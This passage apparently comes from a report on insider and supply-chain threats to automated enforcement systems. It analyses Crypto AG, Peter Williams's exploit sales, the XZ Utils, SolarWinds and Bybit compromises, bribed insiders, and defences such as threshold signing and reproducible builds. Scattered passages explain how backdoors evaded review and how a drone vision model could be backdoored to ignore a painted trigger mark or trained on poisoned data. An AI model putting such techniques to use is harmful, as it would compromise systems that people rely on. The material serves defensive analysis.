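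Crypto AG sued Bühler, and in 1995 he agreed to declare his accusations groundless and to pay 100,000 francs each time he spoke to the press. He died in 2018, before the CIA history became public. His case frightened the Germans and contributed to the BND's decision to sell its share to the CIA, which became the sole owner in June 1994.

### What the buyers could check

Customers could take apart the machines they owned, and several found real weaknesses. Italy, Egypt, Syria, Austria, Yugoslavia and Argentina all complained. But customers could not tell from a weak algorithm whether its designer had been careless or corrupt, and they usually asked the supplier for a better one. The Argentine navy confronted Wagner in June 1979 and accepted a repair that the NSA had designed. After the Falklands War of 1982, when Argentina realised that its enemies had read its messages, Widman flew to Buenos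 Aires and blamed some old voice scramblers, and the Argentines kept buying the machines.

Even a technically capable state could fail to settle a specific accusation of rigging. After Frutiger's complaint, the Swiss army's signals office spent years trying to get a suspect machine that the company had sold abroad, until a neighbouring country provided one in 1982. The office found a discrepancy between the machine's circuits and its user documentation, but concluded in 1983 that it could neither prove the rigging nor rule it out.

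Hagelin had insisted that Switzerland get secure machines, and GPDel says every check has confirmed that Crypto AG supplied them. GPDel gives much of the credit to Swiss experts who could test the devices and influence their design, and it argues that a government can do this only with a domestic supplier. The experts matter more than the supplier's location, which is a weak guarantee on its own, since Crypto AG was itself in Switzerland and another Swiss firm sold the federal administration insecure devices. Reproducible builds, which let outsiders confirm that a program matches its published source code, would not have exposed a weakness that was part of the design.

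### Reading messages and commanding machines

Crypto AG is the closest historical precedent for an attack on an automated army or police force through its supplier. The two spy agencies ran the operation together for 23 years, and the CIA continued it alone for more than two decades, while customers kept paying for the rigged machines. A government that buys patrol drones from a foreign company and relies on it for repairs would be in much the same position as Crypto AG customers such as Egypt and Argentina.

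Crypto AG is a limited precedent for a backdoor in a drone. Its machines enciphered and deciphered messages exactly as their owners expected, while codebreakers far away used computers to read the intercepted traffic. This is a large part of why the secret survived. A drone with a backdoor has to do something wrong in front of witnesses when the attacker uses it. The attacker may therefore get only one chance, though that may be enough for someone planning a coup.

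Anyone else who finds a deliberate weakness can also exploit it. During the Falklands War, the Dutch navy, which was not one of Crypto AG's owners, showed the British how to read messages encrypted on Argentina's Crypto AG machines. A similar flaw in a weapon could let a third country take control of it.

Spörndli and Caflisch had an advantage that engineers in an automated force may lack, because attacking ciphers is an established discipline. An engineer who recovers a message without the key has proved that the design is weak. Testers looking for a hidden cue in a vision model have no comparable method. Academic research eventually made Crypto AG's algorithms much harder to rig. By the late 1980s, customers had learned enough from the public debate about cryptography that the NSA struggled to devise a weakness they would not notice.

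## Peter Williams, the defence contractor manager who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker

Peter Williams, an Australian, ran a hacking-tool company owned by the American defence contractor L3Harris. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight of its products and sold them to a Russian broker. Like Tolkachev, he volunteered and copied secrets without altering the originals. But he had no known quarrel with the countries he betrayed and seems to have found a buyer on his first attempt.

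Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, now called the Australian Signals Directorate, from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*. His section took security products apart to look for hidden flaws before the government allowed them on classified networks, which is the kind of checking that Crypto AG's customers needed. By 2016 he had moved to a private firm, reportedly Linchpin Labs. L3Harris bought it in 2018 and merged it with another Australian firm, Azimuth Security, to form Trenchant. Azimuth had made the tool the FBI used to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone in 2016. Williams moved to Trenchant's Washington office in July 2023 and became general manager in October 2024.

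Williams pleaded guilty, so the evidence was never tested at trial. The facts come from the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), a statement of the offence filed with his plea, and what both sides sent the judge before sentencing. The fullest account of these documents is *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, in Zetter Zero Day, a journalist's computer security newsletter. The court sealed the company's and the intelligence agencies' statements about the harm, and prosecutors have never identified the software the stolen tools attacked.

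### Exploits and the brokers who buy them

An exploit is code or a technique that uses a mistake in software to do something the owner has not allowed, such as reading the messages on a phone. A zero-day exploit uses a mistake that has no patch, usually because the software's maker doesn't know about it and so has had zero days to fix it. Once the maker issues a patch, the exploit may stop working unless its author finds a way around it.

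Exploits matter to enforcement systems because they can bypass the signature check. Even if a patrol drone refuses every unsigned update, an attacker who knows of a flaw in the software that handles its radio messages might be able to run code on it without sending an update. Nothing suggests that the tools Williams stole worked on weapons, but prosecutors said they could have given a buyer access to millions of computers and devices around the world.

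Western governments buy exploits too. Uren argues that they cannot realistically develop all their exploits in-house and share them. The NSA wants exploits it can use covertly for years, whereas the FBI may have to defend its methods in court, and many smaller agencies lack the staff to write their own. Trenchant sold exploits only to the US government and selected allies.

The Russian broker, Operation Zero, buys exploits and says it resells them only outside NATO. Its legal name is Matrix LLC, and OFAC (2026), the US Treasury's sanctions office, dates its founding to 27 September 2021. Its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, was then 27. The Treasury said he used social media to recruit hackers and develop relationships with foreign intelligence agencies (*Treasury sanctions Russian zero-day broker accused of buying exploits stolen*, 2026). In September 2023 the company publicly offered between $200,000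 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits. Because it publishes its prices, any engineer can look up what an employer's secrets would fetch, so the broker doesn't need to search for engineers with debts.

### Eight contracts signed "John Taylor"

In April 2022 Williams opened an encrypted email account under the name John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, then barely six months old. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), the buyer agreed to pay him about $240,000 in cryptocurrency for the first tool, with further payments once it had confirmed that the tool worked and if he kept it working.

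The CIA put Tolkachev off for fourteen months, largely because it could not tell him from a KGB plant. Operation Zero could check what it was buying more easily, by running the code. It did not need to know who John Taylor was or where he worked, and may never have found out. An engineer who offered to tamper with a drone would be harder to trust, because the buyer could not check in advance that the altered file would get past review. But an engineer could sell knowledge of an existing flaw in the drone's software much as Williams sold his exploits.

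Williams signed a separate contract for each tool. In one, dated 4 December 2023, the broker promised him $2 million, which is consistent with a bounty it had advertised that September. In another, he agreed to provide at least three months of technical support for $10,000 a month. These terms gave him a reason to stay in his job, where he could see what the broker would need next.

At some point he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians. He then sold Operation Zero at least one more tool. His lawyer told the court that he had chosen the products he thought least likely to cause harm. He may have believed that in 2022, but by the last sale he knew that he could not control who got them.

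### Four million, 1.3 million and 35 million dollars

Williams was to receive a little over $4 million under the contracts, though the US Attorney in Washington put the figure at "up to $4 million". Three of the prices are public: $240,000, $2 million and, for the last tool, $500,000. That leaves an average of about $250,000 for each of the other five tools.

He received only about $1.3 million, because much of the promised money depended on later payments. *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, lists as part of his sentence $1.3 million in forfeiture, which takes away the proceeds of a crime, and a separate $1.3 million in restitution, which compensates the victim.

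The $35 million figure came from Williams, who told FBI agents that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* presents it as a loss to the company that Williams had admitted, and prosecutors asked for all of it in restitution. His lawyer objected that the defence had received only a summary of the losses the day before sentencing. In May 2026 the court cancelled a sealed hearing on restitution and ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, as Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports. With the earlier order, he owes $11.3 million in restitution.

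The court's figure is a better guide to the company's loss than Williams's guess, though the evidence behind it remains secret. Neither figure covers the harm to the governments that relied on the tools or to anyone hacked with them. Greene reports in *Peter Williams* that the Australian Signals Directorate would not say whether the sales had compromised any of its systems.

Williams sold the tools for a small part of what they were worth to his employer, about 12% of the restitution or 4% of the $35 million estimate. The value of a secret is therefore a poor guide to the bribe needed to get it. Prosecutors said Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the period of the thefts, well above what he got from the Russians.

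### Depression, money trouble and greed

Williams told the judge that he had suffered from depression and anxiety since early 2020 and was burnt out when he began selling the tools. His wife described a growing workload and a painful company restructuring, and said he would not step back because his staff depended on him. His brother also cited Williams's chronic back pain and the financial pressure of being the family's only earner. All three were writing in the hope of a shorter sentence, which is a reason for caution, though their accounts may still be true.

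The claim of money trouble is the weakest. Williams earned more than $775,000 in 2024. While he was selling the tools, he spent over $700,000 on holidays and bought a Tesla, a Porsche and $5,000 worth of luggage. In June 2025 he made a $300,000 down payment on a house costing about $1.5 million. His lawyer said he spent the money to make up for time away from his family. He may still have felt short of money, but any shortage came from how he chose to live.

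Depression is harder to dismiss as an explanation. By his account, the symptoms began two years before the first sale, though he started treatment only in August 2025, after he had confessed. His lawyer called the crimes "an unfortunate period of extraordinarily poor judgment", a strange description of eight contracts that Williams negotiated over three years under a false name. Exhaustion might have made the first sale easier for him to justify, but it can't account for the other seven, and Williams himself accepted that his illness did not cause the crimes.

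Prosecutors argued that greed motivated him, and that he chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest prices on the open market. Greed fits the evidence best, but it does not explain why he began in April 2022, after years of good pay in the same business, and neither side has said what prompted him.

An employer looking for warning signs would have had little to go on. Williams had served in the Australian air force reserves and in an intelligence agency that must have vetted him before giving him access to its classified systems. Continuous vetting, the automated checking of a cleared person's records throughout employment, might have picked up unexplained deposits. His spending would have been harder to flag, because an executive on his salary can plausibly own a Porsche and take expensive holidays, though the same purchases by a junior engineer would have stood out. His wife noticed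 that he was under strain, but strain is common among managers, very few of whom sell secrets.

### The manager who oversaw the leak inquiry

Trenchant kept its exploits on a network with no connection to the internet, which is a good defence against outside hackers but does little to stop a manager with legitimate access. Williams had "super user" rights, so he could see everything on the network, including the products and the logs of users' activity. Nobody has accused him of altering the logs, but he could read the records an investigator would use to find him.

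The first known warning came in October 2024, thirty months after Williams first contacted the Russian broker, when the FBI told Trenchant that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. The company opened an inquiry and put Williams, its new general manager, in charge of the person conducting it. The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network except a former employee, who had improperly connected a device to the internet that was supposed to stay offline. Trenchant reported this to the FBI in November.

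In February 2025 a Trenchant developer went to the London office for what he had been told was a team-building exercise. There, Williams told him by video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. The company later fired him. Colleagues told him he was suspected of stealing exploits for Google's Chrome browser. The developer told the news site TechCrunch that he had worked only on iPhone exploits, had no access to the Chrome ones and was a scapegoat. Prosecutors said that Williams "stood idly by" while a subordinate took the blame for his conduct. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* points out that court documents do not make clear whether Williams steered suspicion towards the man. He did not have to, because an investigator who reported to Williams was already unlikely to investigate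 him.

The FBI ran an investigation independent of Trenchant's. On 2 July 2025 Williams met its agents voluntarily and told them how an insider would most probably have taken the code. He later admitted that this was his own method. He had sent the Russians the last tool only days before that meeting. He confessed at a second interview on 6 August, when the agents confronted him with his contracts, receipts for the cryptocurrency payments and evidence of his anonymous email accounts.

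The published accounts do not explain how the FBI obtained the contracts, so it is hard to judge whether a more careful seller would have escaped. They do show that the first clue came from resale. Brokers make money by reselling tools, and each new customer is another chance for someone to recognise the code. A foreign intelligence service that bought a way into an army's drones would have good reason to keep it secret, so the drones' makers might never get such a warning.

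Copying also leaves the original in place, which helps explain why nobody at Trenchant noticed anything missing. Tampering with a drone's software, by contrast, leaves an altered file that colleagues may inspect. This makes tampering difficult for a junior engineer, but a general manager may be able to choose the inspectors or overrule them.

The law firm King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) recommends that companies use access controls, staff training, monitoring and strict procedures for departing employees. Departure procedures would not have stopped Williams, because he was being promoted, not leaving. Monitoring would have helped only if the people reading the logs did not work for him. A two-person rule for copying anything off the secure network would have forced him to recruit or deceive a colleague for each theft. L3Harris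 could have assigned the inquiry to investigators from outside Trenchant who reported to someone other than its general manager. Executives at AI companies pose the same problem if they can both access a model and direct the staff who guard it.

CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes that prosecutors accused neither Trenchant nor L3Harris of wrongdoing. Unlike Crypto AG's owners, L3Harris had good reason to want the truth, but if an employee had reported useful information in the winter of 2024, it might still have been passed up to Williams.

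### Prison for the seller and sanctions on the buyer

Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026, followed by three years of supervised release. Prosecutors, who had charged him with stealing trade secrets rather than espionage, had asked for nine years and a $250,000 fine. His lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products and that no evidence showed he knew the Russian government would get them. AliKhan replied that theft from a company selling such software to allied governments "necessarily implicates national security".

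The threat of a longer prison sentence would probably not have stopped Williams. He sent the last tool in June 2025, for a first payment of $300,000, even though he knew the FBI was investigating the thefts. He may have felt safe because the company's own inquiry had already ended without identifying him.

On the day of the sentencing, the US government imposed sanctions on Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and five associated people and companies. The sanctions on Zelenyuk and two of his companies were the first under a 2023 law against foreigners who profit from stolen American trade secrets. The sanctions freeze any property the targets have in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with them. That may put off customers who need American banks, but it is unlikely to cripple a broker that operates from St Petersburg and pays in cryptocurrency. Zelenyuk had already set up a company in the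 United Arab Emirates. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says he probably did so partly to get around earlier sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

The Treasury said that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom it did not name. In March 2026, Franceschi-Bicchierai reported in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (2026) that L3Harris had probably designed Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit that had been used in attacks in Ukraine and China. Two former employees said that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) repeats speculation that the kit leaked when a Trenchant employee sold it to Russia. No public court document connects Williams to Coruna. If he did sell it, tools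 he sold to one broker reached both Russian government spies and Chinese criminals.

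## XZ Utils, SolarWinds and Bybit: three ways to a trusted signature

An attacker who wants machines to accept a malicious update needs genuine approval, but does not have to pay anyone for it. The attacker who targeted XZ Utils, a free file-compression program, became the person who signed its releases. At SolarWinds, an American software company, intruders altered a product before the company signed it. At Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, thieves changed what the signers saw on their screens.

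The XZ Utils, SolarWinds and Bybit attackers tampered with working systems, whereas Tolkachev and Williams copied secrets. The three attacks are therefore better evidence of whether an altered file can get past reviewers. None of the systems was a weapon, and no evidence has emerged that anyone took a bribe in these attacks.

### The volunteer who handed over XZ Utils

Lasse Collin helped design the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008, and in 2021 he was still maintaining XZ Utils without pay. On 29 October that year, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch, as Cox recounts in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), and followed it with more good patches.

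In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's patches. A month later another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained a related program. Collin apologised for his slowness. In June he explained that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Kumar accused him of choking the project, and Ens suggested that he hand part of it to someone else. On 29 June Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

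The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks the complainers were probably fake, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control. Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site, counts Tan, Kumar and Ens as three identities that jointly pressured Collin.

By December 2022 Tan was adding changes directly, and in March 2023, less than 17 months after the first patch, Tan published a release for the first time. The Intercept (2024) reported that, as a co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone else's approval. The attacker gained this access by helping an exhausted maintainer, without needing a debt or grievance to exploit. The help was real, and one of the early patches fixed a fault in the project's reproducible builds, a safeguard against this sort of tampering.

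In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in the project's test files. Reviewers had little reason to study them, because the project had long made such files by hand, without readable source code. The release package Tan published on 24 February included a script that activated the backdoor, but the public source code did not. On some widely used versions of Linux, the backdoor let its author run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to control remote computers, without logging in.

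Tan then lobbied Linux distributors to adopt the new version. An account called Hans Jansen, which had contributed some of the groundwork in 2023, reappeared in March 2024 to ask Debian, a large Linux distribution, to update.

### Half a second

The backdoor had faults. On 4 March, Red Hat, which sells a commercial version of Linux, and related projects began to see errors from a tool that checks for memory problems. Tan published a supposed fix as a diversion, then quietly replaced the backdoor files with corrected ones. The attacker may have been in a hurry, because another developer had meanwhile proposed an unrelated change to Linux that would have cut the link between XZ and SSH.

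Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who said he was not a security researcher, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new XZ and 0.3 seconds without it. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the delay to the XZ project itself. He alerted Debian privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

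The release had been public for almost five weeks, and several distributors had packaged it without recognising the backdoor. Nearly every Linux system includes XZ Utils, but this release had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux, so the damage was much smaller than it could have been. A better-written backdoor might not have slowed logins enough for Freund to notice.

Nobody has publicly identified who was behind Jia Tan, and Mastronardi (2026) argues in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, that nobody may ever do so. Freund considered whether someone had hijacked an honest maintainer's computer, but thought this less likely because Tan had discussed the false fixes on several mailing lists. More than two years of patient work suggests a well-funded organisation, perhaps an intelligence service, though it does not show which one.

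A signature check could not have helped, because Tan was entitled to sign. In a reply to Freund's message, Liguori (2024) warned that the attacker clearly had the signing key and could alter older releases too. Feross Aboukhadijeh, head of the security company Socket, told Duo that the attack was very hard to deal with because it came from the person "legitimately authorized to publish".

### SolarWinds signed a file its reviewers had never seen

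SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. On 15 April 2021, the US and UK governments attributed the attack on Orion to Russia (Ashdown, 2021). SecurityWeek identifies the service responsible as the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence agency.

According to SolarWinds, the intruders had been inside its systems for at least nine months before they first tested their method in October 2019. The company never established how they got in, but it listed three likely routes: an unknown flaw in another firm's product, a guessed password, or a tricked employee.

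The SolarWinds attackers targeted the build system rather than the stored source code. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that investigated the breach, describes a hidden program that checked every second whether the server was building Orion. When it was, the program swapped one source file for a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original after the build finished. A failed build would have led developers to investigate, so the program checked that the file it was replacing was the one it expected. It also suppressed warnings that the added code might have caused.

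Developers who checked the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed what its build system had produced, and customers' computers verified the signature as genuine. The company shipped the altered versions between March and June 2020, and the attack did not become public until December.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds estimates that the intruders went on to hack fewer than 100 of them. The US government counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to Vumetric's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector* (2021). Both figures suggest the intruders chose their victims carefully, which probably also helped them stay hidden.

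Customers who kept Orion on servers without internet access were safe, because the backdoor had to contact its operators before it could do anything. Keeping an enforcement system offline would offer little protection against a backdoor that responds to what the system sees. If a drone has been trained to ignore vehicles with a certain painted mark, an attacker can trigger the backdoor by painting that mark on a truck.

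The breach led to years of legal trouble for SolarWinds, but the outcome gives other suppliers little guidance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its chief information security officer in 2023, then dropped the case at its own discretion, as it announced in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025).

### What Bybit's signers saw

On the night of 21 February 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, logged on to approve what looked like a routine transfer of ether, a cryptocurrency. Half an hour later his finance chief called to say that hackers had got in, according to The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025). The thieves took more than $1.4 billion in assets, including 401,347 ether. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI blamed a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor.

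Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three people to approve each transfer. The signers used Safe{Wallet}, a web application made by another organisation, and the thieves attacked that supplier. On 4 February one of its developers, among the very few staff with a high level of access, downloaded what appeared to be a stock-investment simulator, probably because someone had persuaded them to. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that the hackers then hijacked the developer's active login sessions, which let them avoid the usual second identity check.

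The thieves changed the web application so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that when one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer, the altered code sent a different instruction to be signed, then restored the original details for the next signer to see. The instruction they signed replaced the program that ran the wallet with one the thieves controlled.

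The signers had separate hardware devices that hold the signing keys and can display a transaction before signing it. CertiK, a blockchain security firm, cites Zhou's account that the screen showed a legitimate transfer while the devices received the malicious one. But the data on such a device is hard to read, and some models show hardly anything useful. One field gave the type of operation, but this would not have looked new, because Bybit had made a legitimate transfer of the same type in January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the web page and approved the rest without checking it carefully.

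The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said outside investigators found no flaw in Safe's source code or in the contracts that control its wallets. As at SolarWinds, only the version of the code that people used was compromised.

Bybit could have learned from the theft of $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender, in October 2024. The Block reports that a North Korean hacker posed as a former contractor and sent a malicious file. The laptops it infected showed ordinary transactions while the signing devices approved malicious ones. Radiant had required at least three signatures, and several developers had reviewed and simulated each transaction. A two-person rule would also have failed, because both people would have seen false information.

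### Three of five signers, one build system

In the simplest form of threshold signing, the maker builds five public keys into every drone. The drone installs a file only if at least three of the five matching signing keys have signed the file's fingerprint. Bybit's wallet counted separate signatures in much the same way.

Another form divides a single signing key so that nobody ever holds all of it. If three people must all take part, the maker can split the RSA key *d* into three shares with *d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃. Each person raises the fingerprint *h* to the power of their own share, and multiplying the results gives

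*h*^*d*₁ × *h*^*d*₂ × *h*^*d*₃ = *h*^*d* (mod *n*)

which is the ordinary signature. More elaborate arithmetic allows any three of five shares to produce it. Either way, a thief who steals one key or bribes one signer cannot release anything.

At XZ Utils, one person could publish a release alone. Threshold signing would have forced Tan to get at least one more approval, but it is doubtful that Collin would have refused. He is listed as the person who entered a change by Tan in February 2024 that disabled a security feature with a tiny deliberate typo, and Cox thinks he probably missed the typo.

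Suppose five people can sign updates for a fleet of patrol drones, any three signatures are enough, and all five people are honest. Reviewers approve the source code of a new version, which should produce a file with the fingerprint *h*. Intruders in the build system add a backdoor, as happened at SolarWinds, which changes the file's fingerprint to *h*′.

Each signer downloads the file, computes its fingerprint and compares it with the one on the release page. Even a careful signer can't detect the backdoor this way, because the build system supplied both the file and the published fingerprint, so the two match. All three signers approve the release, and the backdoored file reaches every drone with three genuine signatures.

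Some invented numbers show how little extra signers help. Let each signer have a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and let the build system have a 5% chance of being under an intruder's control. The chance that at least three of the five signers are corrupt is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%. Adding the risk from the build system brings the total to about 5.8%, compared with 14.5% if one signer could approve a release alone. Requiring all five signatures would reduce it only to 5.0%, and no number of further signers could take it lower.

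If the signers also had to match the file against one from a second build system, with its own independent 5% risk, the total risk would fall to about 1.1%. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice because real risks are rarely independent. For example, one administrator may look after both systems.

### Building the file twice

The second build system only works as a check if untampered builds of the same code always produce identical files. Often they do not, because the files include the time of the build or details of the computer that made them. Developers have to remove these differences to make a build reproducible, so that a separate team can repeat it and compare the files' fingerprints.

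That check addresses almost exactly what went wrong at SolarWinds. The stored source code was clean, so an independent build would have differed from the one the company shipped. SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three environments with separate credentials and comparing the results. The company later said that one environment has no internet connection and that it destroys temporary build machines after each task to prevent intruders from remaining on them.

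Enough signers have to use the independent result. If three of the five still rely on the first build system, they can approve the altered file whatever the other two find. The organisation can rule that any mismatch stops the release, or it can let no more than two signers rely on the same system, which would require at least three build systems for five signers.

The check would have been less effective for XZ Utils. Comparing the release package with the public source code would have exposed the extra script, and Arch Linux, another distributor, switched to building directly from the public code on the day Freund raised the alarm. But most of the backdoor was in the public code, disguised as test files, and comparing two teams' builds does not reveal malicious code in the source they both used.

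### A public list of releases

A release log is a list of every file that a maker has signed. To make it hard to rewrite, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. If *h*ᵢ is the fingerprint of the newest release and *H* is the function that computes fingerprints, the new entry is

*c*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *h*ᵢ)

so that changing an old entry changes all the later ones, and anyone who kept a copy can tell. The machines refuse a file that isn't on the list, while the maker and outsiders watch the list for releases that nobody planned.

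A public log is most useful against a stolen key or a secret version made for one victim. The altered Safe{Wallet} code was aimed only at Bybit. If the signers' computers had checked the application's files against a public log, the thieves would have had to announce the new version or have it rejected. A log might also have helped in a more recent case. *AOMEI Backupper Compromised in Short-Burst Supply Chain Campaign* (Arghire, October 2026) describes how attackers tampered with a backup program several times, for short periods, to deliver a backdoor. Such brief changes are easy to miss without a permanent record.

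SolarWinds records and signs each step of a build in an internal database that it says cannot be altered. This helps its investigators, but customers can't monitor the database. An army may have good reasons not to reveal when it updates its drones, but it could publish only fingerprints of the updates, or let a parliamentary body or another ministry keep a copy of the log. Such a log would not have helped against the XZ Utils attack, because the malicious release was public from its first day.

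### A screen the attacker does not control

Bybit's signers needed to see the real transaction. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers recompute the transaction's fingerprint on a separate, secure computer and compare it, character by character, with the one on the hardware device. An attacker would then have to control the separate computer or the device as well as the web page.

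People tire of comparing long strings of characters, especially when the strings have always matched. Rivas and colleagues suggest making the task simpler. Bybit's wallet could do far more than Bybit needed. A wallet limited to plain transfers could have described each one in words a signer would understand. They also suggest an internal service that checks every transaction against fixed rules. A rule against replacing the wallet's controlling program would not have depended on anyone's attention.

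An AI model is much harder to display, because no screen can translate billions of weights into a description of how a drone will treat a truck. A signer can still confirm, on an independent device, that the file awaiting approval has the same fingerprint as the file the testers examined. This check would catch someone who swaps the model between testing and signing, but not poisoned training data, because the testers would have examined the poisoned model too.

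### Who had adopted these measures by 2026

Commercial software firms provide the clearest public evidence that the method is practical on a large scale. Red Hat says it built more than two million pieces of software for customers in 2025 and has since achieved fully reproducible builds. SolarWinds changed its build process across all its products after the attack. Both companies are describing their own work.

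It is much harder to tell how far military and AI developers have followed. Armies and weapons makers seldom publish how they build and sign software, and a general promise of secure development is not enough to tell whether three signers depend on one server. Some secrecy is reasonable, but it means that a parliament or a foreign buyer, much like Crypto AG's customers, has to take the developer's word that the system is secure.

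AI developers can make the final packaging of a model reproducible, but rarely its training. Large models train on many chips at once, and small differences in the order of the arithmetic lead to slightly different weights. Repeating the training would also cost about as much as the original run. An outsider therefore can't just retrain a model and compare fingerprints. The Pentagon's own tests of new Claude models examine behaviour instead, which is sensible but less certain.

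### If signers can be fooled, why bribe them?

These cases suggest that bribery may not be the main danger. The attackers fooled honest people, who had no offer to refuse or report. Deception can also be quick. The Bybit thieves stole the money only 17 days after compromising the developer's laptop. Checking engineers' bank accounts would not have caught any of the three attacks. Deception is probably a cheaper and more common way than bribery to tamper with software that is connected to the internet and has few independent checks.

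But XZ Utils also best illustrates what a willing insider adds. Tan gained access by deceit, then used it as a corrupt employee would. When errors appeared, Tan could explain them away, publish a false fix and repair the backdoor. An honest maintainer who had been tricked into publishing the backdoor might have investigated the errors and found it. The attacker spent more than a year becoming an insider. Bribing an existing one might have saved much of that time.

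A willing insider can also reach systems that an intruder cannot connect to. Williams took Trenchant's exploits from a network cut off from the internet. An engineer on a drone programme would know which tests the team skips when it is behind schedule, and might be senior enough to argue that the second build is a waste of money.

The remedies make bribery more attractive. A better display protects a signer who wants to know what the file is, but a bribed signer will approve it anyway. In the example with five signers and three build systems, an intruder who controls one system can fool at most two people. The third signature has to come from someone who has seen that the fingerprints do not match, so the intruder may have to bribe that person.

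## What bribed contractors were paid: C&M Software, Coinbase and a refused offer at Tesla

Bribes to insiders seldom become public, but figures are available for three criminal cases. A technician at C&M Software, a Brazilian payments company, told police he had taken about $2,700 to let thieves into its systems. Outsourced support staff at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, received $500,000 in bribes, according to a lawsuit. In 2020 an employee of the carmaker Tesla turned down at least $500,000 and reported the man who offered it. All of these insiders were approached, unlike Tolkachev and Williams, who went looking for a buyer.

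The C&M thieves sent false orders through a working system, which is closer to tampering than to theft. The Coinbase bribes bought customer records. The Tesla plotters wanted to plant malicious software to steal data. None of the systems was a weapon, and there is no sign any of the insiders held a security clearance.

### The technician at C&M Software

C&M connects banks and payment companies to Brazil's central bank and to Pix, the country's instant payment system. The security firm Apura wrote the fullest account of the theft, published on the blog of LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean (LACNIC, 2025). After the theft, the central bank cut C&M off, disrupting Pix service at almost 300 institutions.

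João Nazareno Roque, then 48, had a junior technical job at C&M Software. Correio Braziliense (2025) reports that he described himself online as an electrician with more than 20 years' experience who had also installed cable television. The newspaper calls him an outsourced worker, while C&M says only that he had worked there since 2022.

Roque told police that a man approached him in March 2025. According to press reports, they met in a bar in São Paulo. He sold his login and password for 5,000 reais (about $900, by CyberInsider's conversion). A motorcycle courier brought the money and collected the credentials. In May he received another 10,000 reais (about $1,800), in 100-real notes, for typing commands into the company's systems from his own computer. He followed instructions in a shared note-taking app and dealt with four more people by phone, changing phones every 15 days.

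The second request was more dangerous, and by then Roque could not report the gang without admitting that he had sold his password. A small first payment can therefore make it harder for an insider to report later requests.

Starting in the early hours of Monday 30 June, the thieves made 166 Pix transfers in five hours from the reserve account of one C&M client, BMP Money Plus, to 29 companies and 79 individuals. Apura thinks they probably obtained the private keys with which C&M signed payments for its clients. The central bank's payment system does not check for fraud, because the sending institution is supposed to have done so already. It therefore processed the validly signed orders, just as a drone would install a backdoored update that had a valid signature.

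At 4 a.m. someone at another bank phoned a BMP executive about an 18-million-real transfer that had just arrived. BMP alerted C&M an hour later and stopped the transfers at about 7 a.m. Three days after the theft, police arrested Roque, whom the gang no longer needed. He was easy to find because he had used his own account.

### 54,200 reais lost for every real paid

Early estimates of the loss ran from 400 million reais to 4 billion. BMP told police it had lost 541,019,034.96 reais. By October 2025 the Federal Police put the total at 813 million, as Grecchi (2025), in *Operação dá novo golpe nas finanças do PCC*, reports. The Brazilian Report gives that as $151 million. Dividing the total by Roque's 15,000 reais gives

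813,000,000 / 15,000 = 54,200

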